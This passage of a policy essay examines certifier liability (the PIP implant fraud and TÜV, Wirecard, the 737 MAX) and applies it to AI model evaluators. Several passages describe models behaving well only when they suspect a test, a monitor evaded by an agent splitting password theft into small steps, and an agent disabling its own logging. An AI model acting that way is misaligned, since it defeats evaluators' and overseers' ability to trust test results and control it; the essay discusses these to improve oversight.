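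Tests of a model's full ability need different treatment. If a second evaluator gets a model to complete a hacking task that the first said it couldn't do, the first may have been lazy, but it may also have lacked a clever idea that the second had. A bonus for agreeing with the backcheck would encourage both to use the same standard methods. Rewarding evaluators for finding verified abilities or weaknesses that others had missed would be better.

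The broadest judgments are the hardest to backcheck, for the same reasons Cotra doubts talk of "auditing". Two evaluators could read the same evidence about whether a model would resist human control and honestly disagree, and there would be no equivalent of a pollution reading to show who was right. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward whatever is easy to measure, and they might neglect the rest.

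Someone also has to act on accurate reports. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them if it learned the truth. Apollo Research worries that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Changing who chooses and pays evaluators should make their reports more honest, but it would probably improve safety less as long as developers can ignore those reports.

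## Should following the procedure excuse a wrong approval?

An evaluator with no financial reason to please a developer can still pass an unsafe model. It will probably then argue that it isn't at fault because it ran every test the rules required. The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause contains a version of this procedural-compliance defence.

There are good reasons to accept the defence. A certifier controls its steps but not the outcome. It also has to know the rule in advance so that it can set a price, hire staff and decide when to stop testing. It could always run one more test, and if it learns only in court which test it should have run, it could not have obeyed the rule.

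Knowing that a disaster followed a decision makes people more likely to call the decision negligent. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether the risk of a flood justified a city paying for a drawbridge operator, and told them it did if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of those who judged as if no flood had happened yet thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed called the city negligent for not paying. A third group, warned about hindsight, did no better. People judging an AI evaluator after a catastrophe would have the same problem, and a list of steps agreed beforehand would at least give them something to check that doesn't depend on the outcome.

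The defence gives a certifier no reason to look beyond the list. Pursuing a suspicion creates unpaid work and annoys the client, so the certifier may even be better off not understanding what it sees. Courts in France and Germany spent a decade on a case in which they disagreed about whether a certifier had done roughly that or had done nothing wrong.

### How PIP hid its silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. It told its certifier that it filled them with a medical silicone gel from an American supplier, NuSil. From October 2002 it also used an industrial silicone that nobody had approved for the human body. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them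 removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

In Europe, the maker of a risky medical device hires a notified body, a private certifier that a government has designated, and can't sell the device without its certificate. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which had to check that PIP had adequate procedures for making and inspecting implants, that the design met the safety requirements on paper, and that PIP kept following the approved procedures. The rules did not require TÜV Rheinland to cut open an implant.

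TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Before each inspection, PIP switched its production to the approved gel and prepared documents to match. It also deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from its computer records but left the records of its approved gel purchases from NuSil unaltered, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The NuSil purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it, as many as in the previous three years combined.

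### The duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law had required of TÜV, and it answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, usually known as *Schmitt*.

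The EU's device directive required notified bodies to take some steps, such as inspecting the factory and returning periodically, and allowed others, including unannounced visits and product tests. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine devices or read business records. TÜV was therefore right that few steps were compulsory.

The court also rejected several parties' argument that certifiers had full discretion over whether to use their optional powers. A notified body had to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the product no longer met the requirements, and it could hardly do so if it was free to ignore evidence of a problem. It therefore had a "duty to be alert". If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to do everything necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand.

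The court added that notified bodies, although hired by manufacturers, do this work to protect patients. It let each country decide when patients could sue. EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court didn't think this requirement alone gave patients a right to compensation.

Schmitt still lost in the final ruling by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). The outcome depended on whether anything had put TÜV on notice before her operation. An American warning from 2001 concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. A British report from 2000 concerned soya oil fillers. Her lawyers also argued that silicone was easy to swap for another material and that implants were dangerous enough to justify closer checks. The judges called this an abstract danger, which did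 not require special checks even for the riskiest devices.

She had given the lower courts a French government report on the scandal but hadn't explained which parts helped her case. Her lawyers explained this only when it was too late to introduce new facts. The judgment doesn't mention the year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

### Why French courts decided differently

A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in July 2015, finding that TÜV had "fulfilled its obligations", according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court also ruled against TÜV (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). Thousands of other women had meanwhile won a separate case, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements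 du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

| Date | Court | Was TÜV at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Yes |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | No, because nobody had established any warning signs |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 ruling |
| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | Undecided, but patients can sue in principle |
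| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Yes |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Yes, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Yes, but a court in Lyon must reconsider the damages |

The evidence in the case the Cour de cassation decided in May 2023 came largely from the criminal investigation. TÜV's auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department several times from November 2004. The judges agreed with the appeal court that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly. It justified an unannounced visit, which would have uncovered the fraud because PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil about its deliveries would also have uncovered it.

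TÜV argued that the professional standards called for sampling, not for reconciling a company's entire stock. To spot the shortage, an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, calculate how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also pointed out that until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as its competitors'. These are fair points about an ordinary shortage, but they are less convincing for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel and production was unusually high.

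TÜV also argued that only facts the certifier actually knew could count as warning signs. The French courts were right not to accept this, because it would give the most legal protection to certifiers that pay the least attention to their own files.

The Cour de cassation did limit what TÜV might owe. The appeal court had blamed it for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. That made no sense, so the Cour de cassation sent the damages back for another court to consider. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reports that the judges quashed all or part of the rulings under appeal, but leaves out that they upheld the finding of fault. The company also stresses that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, which is true, but a victim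 can still have been careless in failing to notice the fraud.

The latest French rulings support the same conclusion. *Product Liability and Safety* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites two Cour de cassation decisions, from January and June 2024, under which the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced or fact-driven inspections that might have revealed the defect.

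Individual payments have been modest. In early 2023 a court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Awards of that size to the 13,456 claimants admitted in the 2021 case alone would total more than €220 million. The Aix court rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents didn't prove that they had the implant model TÜV had certified.

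In Germany, by contrast, TÜV did not have to pay compensation. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. The announcement doesn't mention that Germany's highest civil court had ruled against the company on a legal question in 2020. In that case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a health insurer sued TÜV for the cost of operations on 26 women. The judges held that patients, and therefore their insurers, could in principle sue a careless notified body. They reasoned that if only the manufacturer could sue, the certifier could be liable for being too strict but never for being too lax.

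The two countries' highest courts were closer on the law than the results suggest. Both accepted that a certifier can owe patients a duty and must do more when there are warning signs. They differed mostly over whether there had been any signs, and their answers depended on who had obtained the purchasing records and explained them to a judge.

### What the EU added to the list

The EU replaced the directive with a regulation in 2017, and several of the new rules seem to respond to the PIP case. Notified bodies must make random, unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. On these visits, they must test a sample of devices or check the manufacturing process. For the riskiest devices, their surveillance must also include testing essential materials and, where appropriate, checking that the quantities a company bought or made match the number of finished products. Generally,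 nobody may lead the audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The regulation also cancelled every existing designation, so all notified bodies had to reapply. A commentary on the website of BVMed (2018), a German association of device makers, complained that this showed considerable distrust of notified bodies and questioned whether all of them deserved it.

A certifier that follows the new list would have a good chance of catching another fraud like PIP's, so the procedural-compliance defence is fairer than it was in 2004. But legislators wrote the list with a known fraud in mind. A manufacturer could buy the right quantity of approved gel, resell it, and fill most of its implants with something else. The quantities would match, and an auditor might catch the fraud only by testing one of the bad implants. The duty to be alert still has to cover whatever the drafters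 didn't foresee.

### Accountants who met their profession's standards

American judges faced a version of the same question in *United States v. Simon* (1969), a criminal case against three accountants who had audited Continental Vending, a vending machine maker. The company's president had been borrowing its money through an affiliate to pay for his stock market dealings. By the time of the audit, the affiliate owed Continental about $3.5 million and couldn't repay it, and most of the collateral was Continental's own shares and bonds. The accountants knew this. A footnote in the accounts disclosed the loans but not who had ended up with the money or what the collateral was.

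Eight leading accountants testified that the profession's standards didn't require the footnote to say more. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury that compliance with these standards was a complete defence. He refused, and told the jurors to decide whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position and, if not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. Compliance was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith. The jury convicted all three, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Henry Friendly.

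*Simon* is an easier case than PIP in one respect, because the accountants had found the problem and kept quiet. The case shows that professional standards don't protect someone who knows that a certificate will mislead its readers, but it doesn't settle whether they protect an auditor who should have known and didn't.

EY's audits of Wirecard, a German payments company, are closer to that. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade. In June 2020 the company admitted that the €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in bank accounts in Asia probably didn't exist. EY blamed an elaborate fraud and said that even thorough audits may miss one that involves many people working together. That is true in general, but the *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.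 Asking the bank is one of the most basic steps in auditing. Journalists and an internal whistleblower had also raised suspicions about Wirecard years before it collapsed.

EY therefore could not easily rely on either half of the defence, since it seems to have skipped an ordinary step and had plenty of warning signs. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and fined five individual auditors.

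A regulator was able to punish EY for bad steps within three years, but the civil cases have moved much more slowly. Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued EY for about €1.5 billion, and thousands of investors brought their own claims. The investors were still arguing about where to bring those claims in February 2025, when Bavaria's highest regional court held that they didn't belong in the group proceedings over Wirecard's false statements. Under German law, investors who had no contract with the auditor generally need to show something close to intent, though ignoring obvious warnings can be reckless enough to qualify.

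### When everyone leaves out the same precaution

In these cases somebody missed a sign or skipped a step. But a certifier may do exactly what its competitors do, see nothing odd, and still miss a danger because the whole industry is careless. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about missing radios on tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Other captains had heard the forecast on the radio and taken shelter.

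The owners argued that most tugs had no radio. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The case is famous for this point, although the trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs already carried a radio. Hand counted mainly the radios that owners supplied, and many belonged to the captains.

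American courts defer more to doctors, who are usually not liable if they did what competent doctors do. One reason is that judges and jurors can understand a radio forecast but not a surgical technique. AI evaluators have a weaker claim to that deference for now, although their work is technical enough that courts might be inclined to treat them like doctors. Medical customs are backed by trials, training and licensing, while evaluators' customs come from a handful of young organisations working with whatever access and time developers gave them.

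### Compliance plus a duty to follow up warning signs

*Schmitt* suggests a rule between excusing everyone who followed the procedure and punishing everyone whose approval turned out wrong. Under this rule, following the procedure protects a certifier until it sees evidence that the product may not meet the standard, or until a competent certifier would have seen such evidence. The certifier must then resolve the doubt or refuse approval.

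| What the certifier did before a wrong approval | If procedure is a full excuse | If it must also follow up warning signs | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Took every step and had no sign of a problem | Excused | Excused | Liable |
| Took every step but ignored a sign of a problem | Excused | Liable | Liable |
| Took every step on a list that omitted a cheap, obvious test | Excused | Excused, unless a court follows *The T.J. Hooper* | Liable |

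A sign of a fault doesn't need to make the fault likely. Suppose that one manufacturer in 500 is cheating. A cheat has a 90% chance of a year-long gap in its purchases of approved material, and an honest company has a 5% chance, perhaps because it stocked up the year before. Among 10,000 manufacturers, 18 of the 20 cheats and 499 of the 9,980 honest companies would show the gap. Only 18 of the 517 companies with the gap, or about 3.5%, would be cheating.

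These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an auditor should phone the supplier even when an innocent explanation is likely, since a call costs almost nothing. Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand put this reasoning into a formula, under which someone is careless if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A weak sign of trouble may justify a phone call, and a stronger one may justify an unannounced visit or a suspended certificate.

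The most serious problem with this rule is that it brings back hindsight bias. Once everyone knows about a fraud, an odd line in a ledger looks like an obvious clue, and people forget the hundreds of odd lines that meant nothing. A court could partly correct for this by mixing the same records with those of honest companies and asking auditors who don't know the outcome what they would follow up. If hardly any picked out the year without gel, it would be unfair to blame TÜV for missing it. Nobody seems to have tried this in the PIP litigation.

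A certifier may also respond by writing less down, or by flagging everything, so that the important warnings get lost. Making it answer for signs it should have seen reduces the temptation to write less, because an empty file would no longer be a defence. Excessive flagging is harder to prevent, but requiring the certifier to explain what it did about each sign would help, because every trivial doubt it raised would add to its work.

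### An evaluator whose model recognised the test

Suppose an evaluator and a developer agree that a model passes if it misbehaves in fewer than 0.5% of 3,000 test runs. It misbehaves in six runs, or 0.2%, so the evaluator signs the approval. The evaluator's files also contain the model's written reasoning. In 2,700 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved well in all of them. All six failures came from the other 300 runs, where the failure rate was 2%, four times the limit. If suspecting a test made no difference to the model's behaviour, the chance of all six failures falling in those 300 runs would be about one in a million.

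The evaluator followed the agreed procedure perfectly. If that were a complete excuse, it would owe nothing to people the model later harmed. Under the rule from *Schmitt*, the evaluator could be liable, because the discrepancy was in its own records and sorting the runs into two groups would have revealed it. The discrepancy resembles the missing gel, but the comparison needed to find it is much easier to make.

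The case is harder when a model never misbehaves but suspects a test in nearly every run, as a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did in the British institute's evaluation. The evaluator then has nothing to compare. It could say, as the German judges said of silicone implants, that this is an abstract danger common to all such products and not evidence against this one. That reasonably answers the claim that the model is unsafe. But a model that recognises a test has something like the notice PIP had of every inspection. That notice wasn't evidence of fraud, but it made PIP's clean reports much less informative.

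If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the evaluator should therefore investigate or refuse to approve it. If the model merely suspects a test almost every time, the evaluator should say so next to its main finding, try more realistic tasks or records of real use, and limit its conclusion to how the model behaves when it thinks someone may be watching. Even comparing the model's behaviour with and without suspicion could mislead, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down, or the scenarios that seemed most realistic may also have been the most tempting.

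TÜV had the legal right to demand documents and arrive unannounced, and the European judges relied on those powers when they said it couldn't ignore evidence. An AI evaluator under a private contract may have to ask the developer for another week of access and may not get it. A court shouldn't hold the evaluator responsible for a test that the developer refused to allow. But the evaluator can always decline to sign, so it should still answer for an approval it gave while an important doubt was unresolved.

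### "Generally accepted" before anyone has accepted anything

The Illinois act requires auditors of frontier developers to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In American accounting, that phrase refers to written standards, which the profession developed partly in response to a scandal. In 1938 McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had not visited the warehouses or written to the supposed customers, and ordinary practice didn't require them to. The profession soon made both steps standard, and over the next decade it set out general standards for audits.

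Before 1939, "generally accepted" auditing included taking the client's word about what was in the warehouse. AI evaluation may be at a similar stage. An Illinois auditor could borrow the existing rules for accountants and other assurance work, which cover independence, supervision, evidence and record-keeping. These would be useful, and an auditor that broke them would have little excuse. But they don't specify how many ways an evaluator should try to get past a filter, or what to do when a model recognises that it is being tested.

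"Generally accepted" could also mean whatever most evaluators currently do. There are so few evaluators that two or three organisations could set the standard by which courts would judge them all. If those organisations all accepted ten days of access because developers offered no more, ten days would become generally accepted. Standards that a public body adopts after hearing from outsiders would avoid some of this problem, though developers will also try to influence those standards.

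Until better standards exist, having followed the procedure should be a weak defence of an evaluator's choice of tests and a stronger defence of how it carried them out. An evaluator could strengthen its defence by recording, before it sees any results, why it chose its tests, what they would miss and which findings would make it investigate further. This record would protect an honest evaluator from being judged in hindsight better than a borrowed checklist would, because a judge could compare what the evaluator did with what it had said it would do. It would also stop an evaluator from waiting until it had seen a strange result to decide that such a result didn't matter.

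Courts would still need a rule like the one in *The T.J. Hooper* for an evaluator that wrote a poor plan and followed it faithfully. To decide whether the plan was poor, a court would need experts, and for some years most of them will probably work for the evaluator, its competitors or the developers.

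## Can a certifier rely on the developer's own staff and data?

The people who know a frontier model best work for its developer. An evaluator that refused to use their test results or hear their explanations would learn much less and have to repeat a lot of expensive work. But the developer wants its model approved. Aircraft regulators have faced this problem for decades and have gone further than AI evaluators by letting a manufacturer's own staff make official findings.

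### How the FAA delegates

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization, an aircraft maker sets up a unit of its own employees to act on the agency's behalf. The maker must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. When the FAA delegates a finding to Boeing's unit, one Boeing employee shows compliance and another, an authorised representative, accepts it. The FAA is supposed to supervise the representatives, review their work where the risks are highest, and issue the certificate itself.

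The FAA does this partly because manufacturers understand their own designs better, and partly because the agency has too few people. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process counted more than 10,000 approvals for new parts in five years, along with thousands of certificates for modified aircraft. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

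The Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

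### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

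Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably when it neared a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review described this as a change from a "relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system". Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of MCAS failed, and the certification plans and preliminary safety assessment didn't describe the expansion.

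Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to notice a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second allowance. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem.

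Boeing had its own evidence against the four-second assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". At the same rate, the stabiliser would move more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four.

A second assumption made the system look safer. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, the safety assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by a one in a thousand chance that the plane would be in a particular part of its flight range. This allowed the failure itself to be as likely as one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the guidance behind this calculation was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard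 practice.

### What reached the FAA

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Investigators found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; an authorised representative agreed | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
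| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS | Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and colleagues discounted them | The representative didn't pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing realised that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of its new planes; a representative agreed to wait until 2020 for the fix | Boeing did not acknowledge the problem until after the first crash |

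In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, Gates (2021) reports that FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the redesign, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings while playing down its importance. But the information did not reach everyone who needed it. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

FAA engineers received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis. The detailed assumptions were in internal documents, at least six of which mentioned the ten-second test. Boeing told the House Committee that it found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA, and explained that the rules didn't require it to share them.

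Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Special Committee gives a slightly different starting point, 35 of 93 certification plans, and explains that the FAA delegated more as it became more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first kept the review of MCAS for itself but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process.

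A regulator can reasonably delegate more as a design becomes familiar, as long as the design stays the same. But the FAA's confidence grew while the software was becoming more dangerous. By the end, the agency had kept only 12 of the 91 tasks (13%). A regulator that can check so little needs to know which parts are new and dangerous, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it.

### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

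Boeing had strong reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so that requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, the employees who could give approvals on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding, but the House Committee documented four cases on the MAX programme in which it thought representatives had failed to represent the FAA's interests.

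The procedures also discouraged representatives from speaking up. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives had to try to resolve questions inside Boeing's unit first. They could call FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. An employee who suspected a manager of hiding a problem would be reluctant to make that call.

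FAA supervision was unlikely to make up for this. Before the crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the problems the agency caught when overseeing delegated work were often minor, such as paperwork errors. Weeks before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that the agency was moving its engineers out of the stage when they could still influence a design.

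### The crashes and who answered for them

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The same malfunction had occurred on that plane the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches to turn off. The captain of that earlier flight didn't record this step in the maintenance log.

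The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after this crash. On March 10, 2019, while managers were still reviewing the engineers' draft report, a false sensor reading again triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Gates recounts that FAA managers never finalised the report because they "considered it overtaken by events".

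Boeing faced lawsuits and investigations around the world, but it was harder to identify who inside the company had been responsible for the decision. The MAX programme's chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the House Committee that he hadn't known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers but didn't supervise them. Boeing had rewarded him with stock options for keeping to the production schedule.

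There is little sign that FAA officials faced personal consequences. At a Senate hearing in 2020, lawmakers from both parties complained that nobody at the agency had lost their job over the crashes, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Suing the agency for relying on Boeing would also have been difficult, because *Varig* protects the FAA's choice of how to divide up certification work. As of September 2020, the House Committee knew of no FAA action against Boeing for delivering about 200 planes with the faulty sensor warning.

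Most of what outsiders know about the approval came from public investigations. The House committee's Democratic staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and whistleblowers supplied more. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

### Changes to the system

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered the FAA to strengthen its oversight. Two months later the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations that overlapped with the act. The FAA accepted all of them, though its target dates for many were almost five years away.

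Some of the recommendations address how information gets lost. Manufacturers would have to notify the FAA of changes to their safety assessments, and the FAA would examine the conflict of interest when the same engineer finalises a design and judges whether it complies. The agency also said it was setting up an office to stop manufacturers from unduly pressuring representatives.

The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its recommendations as open, both concerning failures that mattered for MCAS. One would change how the FAA assesses new technology in an old type of aircraft. The other would improve the procedures and record-keeping of the group that evaluates pilot training.

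New rules won't help much if the regulator still lets the manufacturer influence its tests. Senate staff found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of the work to return the 737 MAX to service, after two crashes had shown why reaction times mattered.

### The defence of delegation

Few of the investigators wanted to abolish delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities use it, and that delegating a lot of work "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. But it sharply criticized how little the FAA had known about MCAS.

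Defenders can also cite the safety record of American airlines. The Special Committee reported that deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. It said the certification system was effective and contributed significantly to this record, although its task was to suggest improvements, not to find fault.

Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019, but to foreign airlines, so the American rate for that year leaves out all 346 deaths. The American record also reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. It is good evidence that flying on an American airline is safe, but weaker evidence that the FAA can safely leave most findings about a new design to its manufacturer.

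The more serious defence is that Boeing withheld information any reviewer would have needed, so delegation wasn't the main problem. Boeing did not submit certification documents showing how much more powerful MCAS had become, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA concluded in a review after the first crash that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. If so, FAA engineers reviewing the same documents themselves might also have approved MCAS.

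Two leading House Republicans said in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the assumptions behind some decisions needed another look. The Department of Transportation OIG also found that both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. This is a reason not to treat the approval as simple rule-breaking, but it does little to defend the process itself.

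Withholding and delegation were also connected failures. At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second test, so people acting for the FAA had information that the FAA itself lacked. A government engineer in the same position would have had much less reason to keep quiet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

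Taking every finding back from Boeing wouldn't have guaranteed this, though. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but the agency didn't pass that knowledge to its other specialists. On another Boeing aircraft, the 787, FAA managers overruled their own experts on lightning protection. Delegation works best for familiar tasks where a later check would catch mistakes, and it worked badly for new software whose dangers depended on assumptions that only Boeing could see.

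### What AI evaluators take from developers

Evaluators of frontier models don't let a developer's employees sign findings for them, but they often rely on the developer's evidence, as METR did for Claude Mythos 5.1. Kierans and colleagues complain that checking the safety of frontier models is largely left to the companies or to evaluators they hire to test the final product.

An evaluator working from a developer's summary is in much the same position as the FAA engineers who read Boeing's. Every number in the summary may be correct. Boeing's four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance, but Boeing left out a test result, and nobody could have discovered the omission by checking the arithmetic. Backchecks can catch a developer that reports false results, but they are much less useful against one that reports true results selectively.

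Evaluators can reduce this risk without repeating all of the developer's work. They could choose some of the tests themselves after seeing the developer's results, and search the internal test records instead of accepting the developer's selection. They should spend most of their time on the claims that would change their conclusion if false. They may be able to take the developer's word on how many languages a model supports, but not on whether the developer's monitors catch an AI agent that disables its own logging.

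Embedded evaluators, like those Amodei wants inside AI companies, are better placed than Boeing's representatives. The evaluators at Anthropic work for METR, so Anthropic can't deny them a promotion. They can also talk to the people who ran the tests, who might mention a result that isn't in any document. But six people can't follow every project in a large company, and they will probably learn of many changes only if someone there tells them.

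### A duty to disclose

The House Committee thought Boeing's silence about the ten-second test "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement". For frontier models, the requirement should cover any internal result that contradicts a safety claim the evaluator has to assess. Limiting it to results the developer considers significant would repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS.

Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that its monitor catches 99% of attempts by an AI agent to steal passwords, but an internal team has found that the rate falls to 60% when the agent splits the theft into small steps. The developer may have good reasons to think real agents won't do this, but it should still disclose the result and give those reasons so that the evaluator can judge them.

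A developer could comply by giving the evaluator more documents than they can make sense of. The description of MCAS on the 737 MAX was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA refuse to accept such descriptions. Kierans and colleagues admire the standards for aviation software, which require documentation that auditors can trace from start to finish, but the MAX shows that extensive documentation can coexist with very little understanding. Evaluators should ask for a single, current document that describes the model, its safeguards and its permissions, and lists the contrary results.

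Disclosure could also discourage developers from running tests that might embarrass them. A partial remedy is to require evidence for every assumption their safety argument depends on, and to treat any assumption without evidence as an open problem. Under this rule, Boeing could have skipped the ten-second test to avoid disclosing it, but it would still have had to justify its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

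### Protection for the people inside

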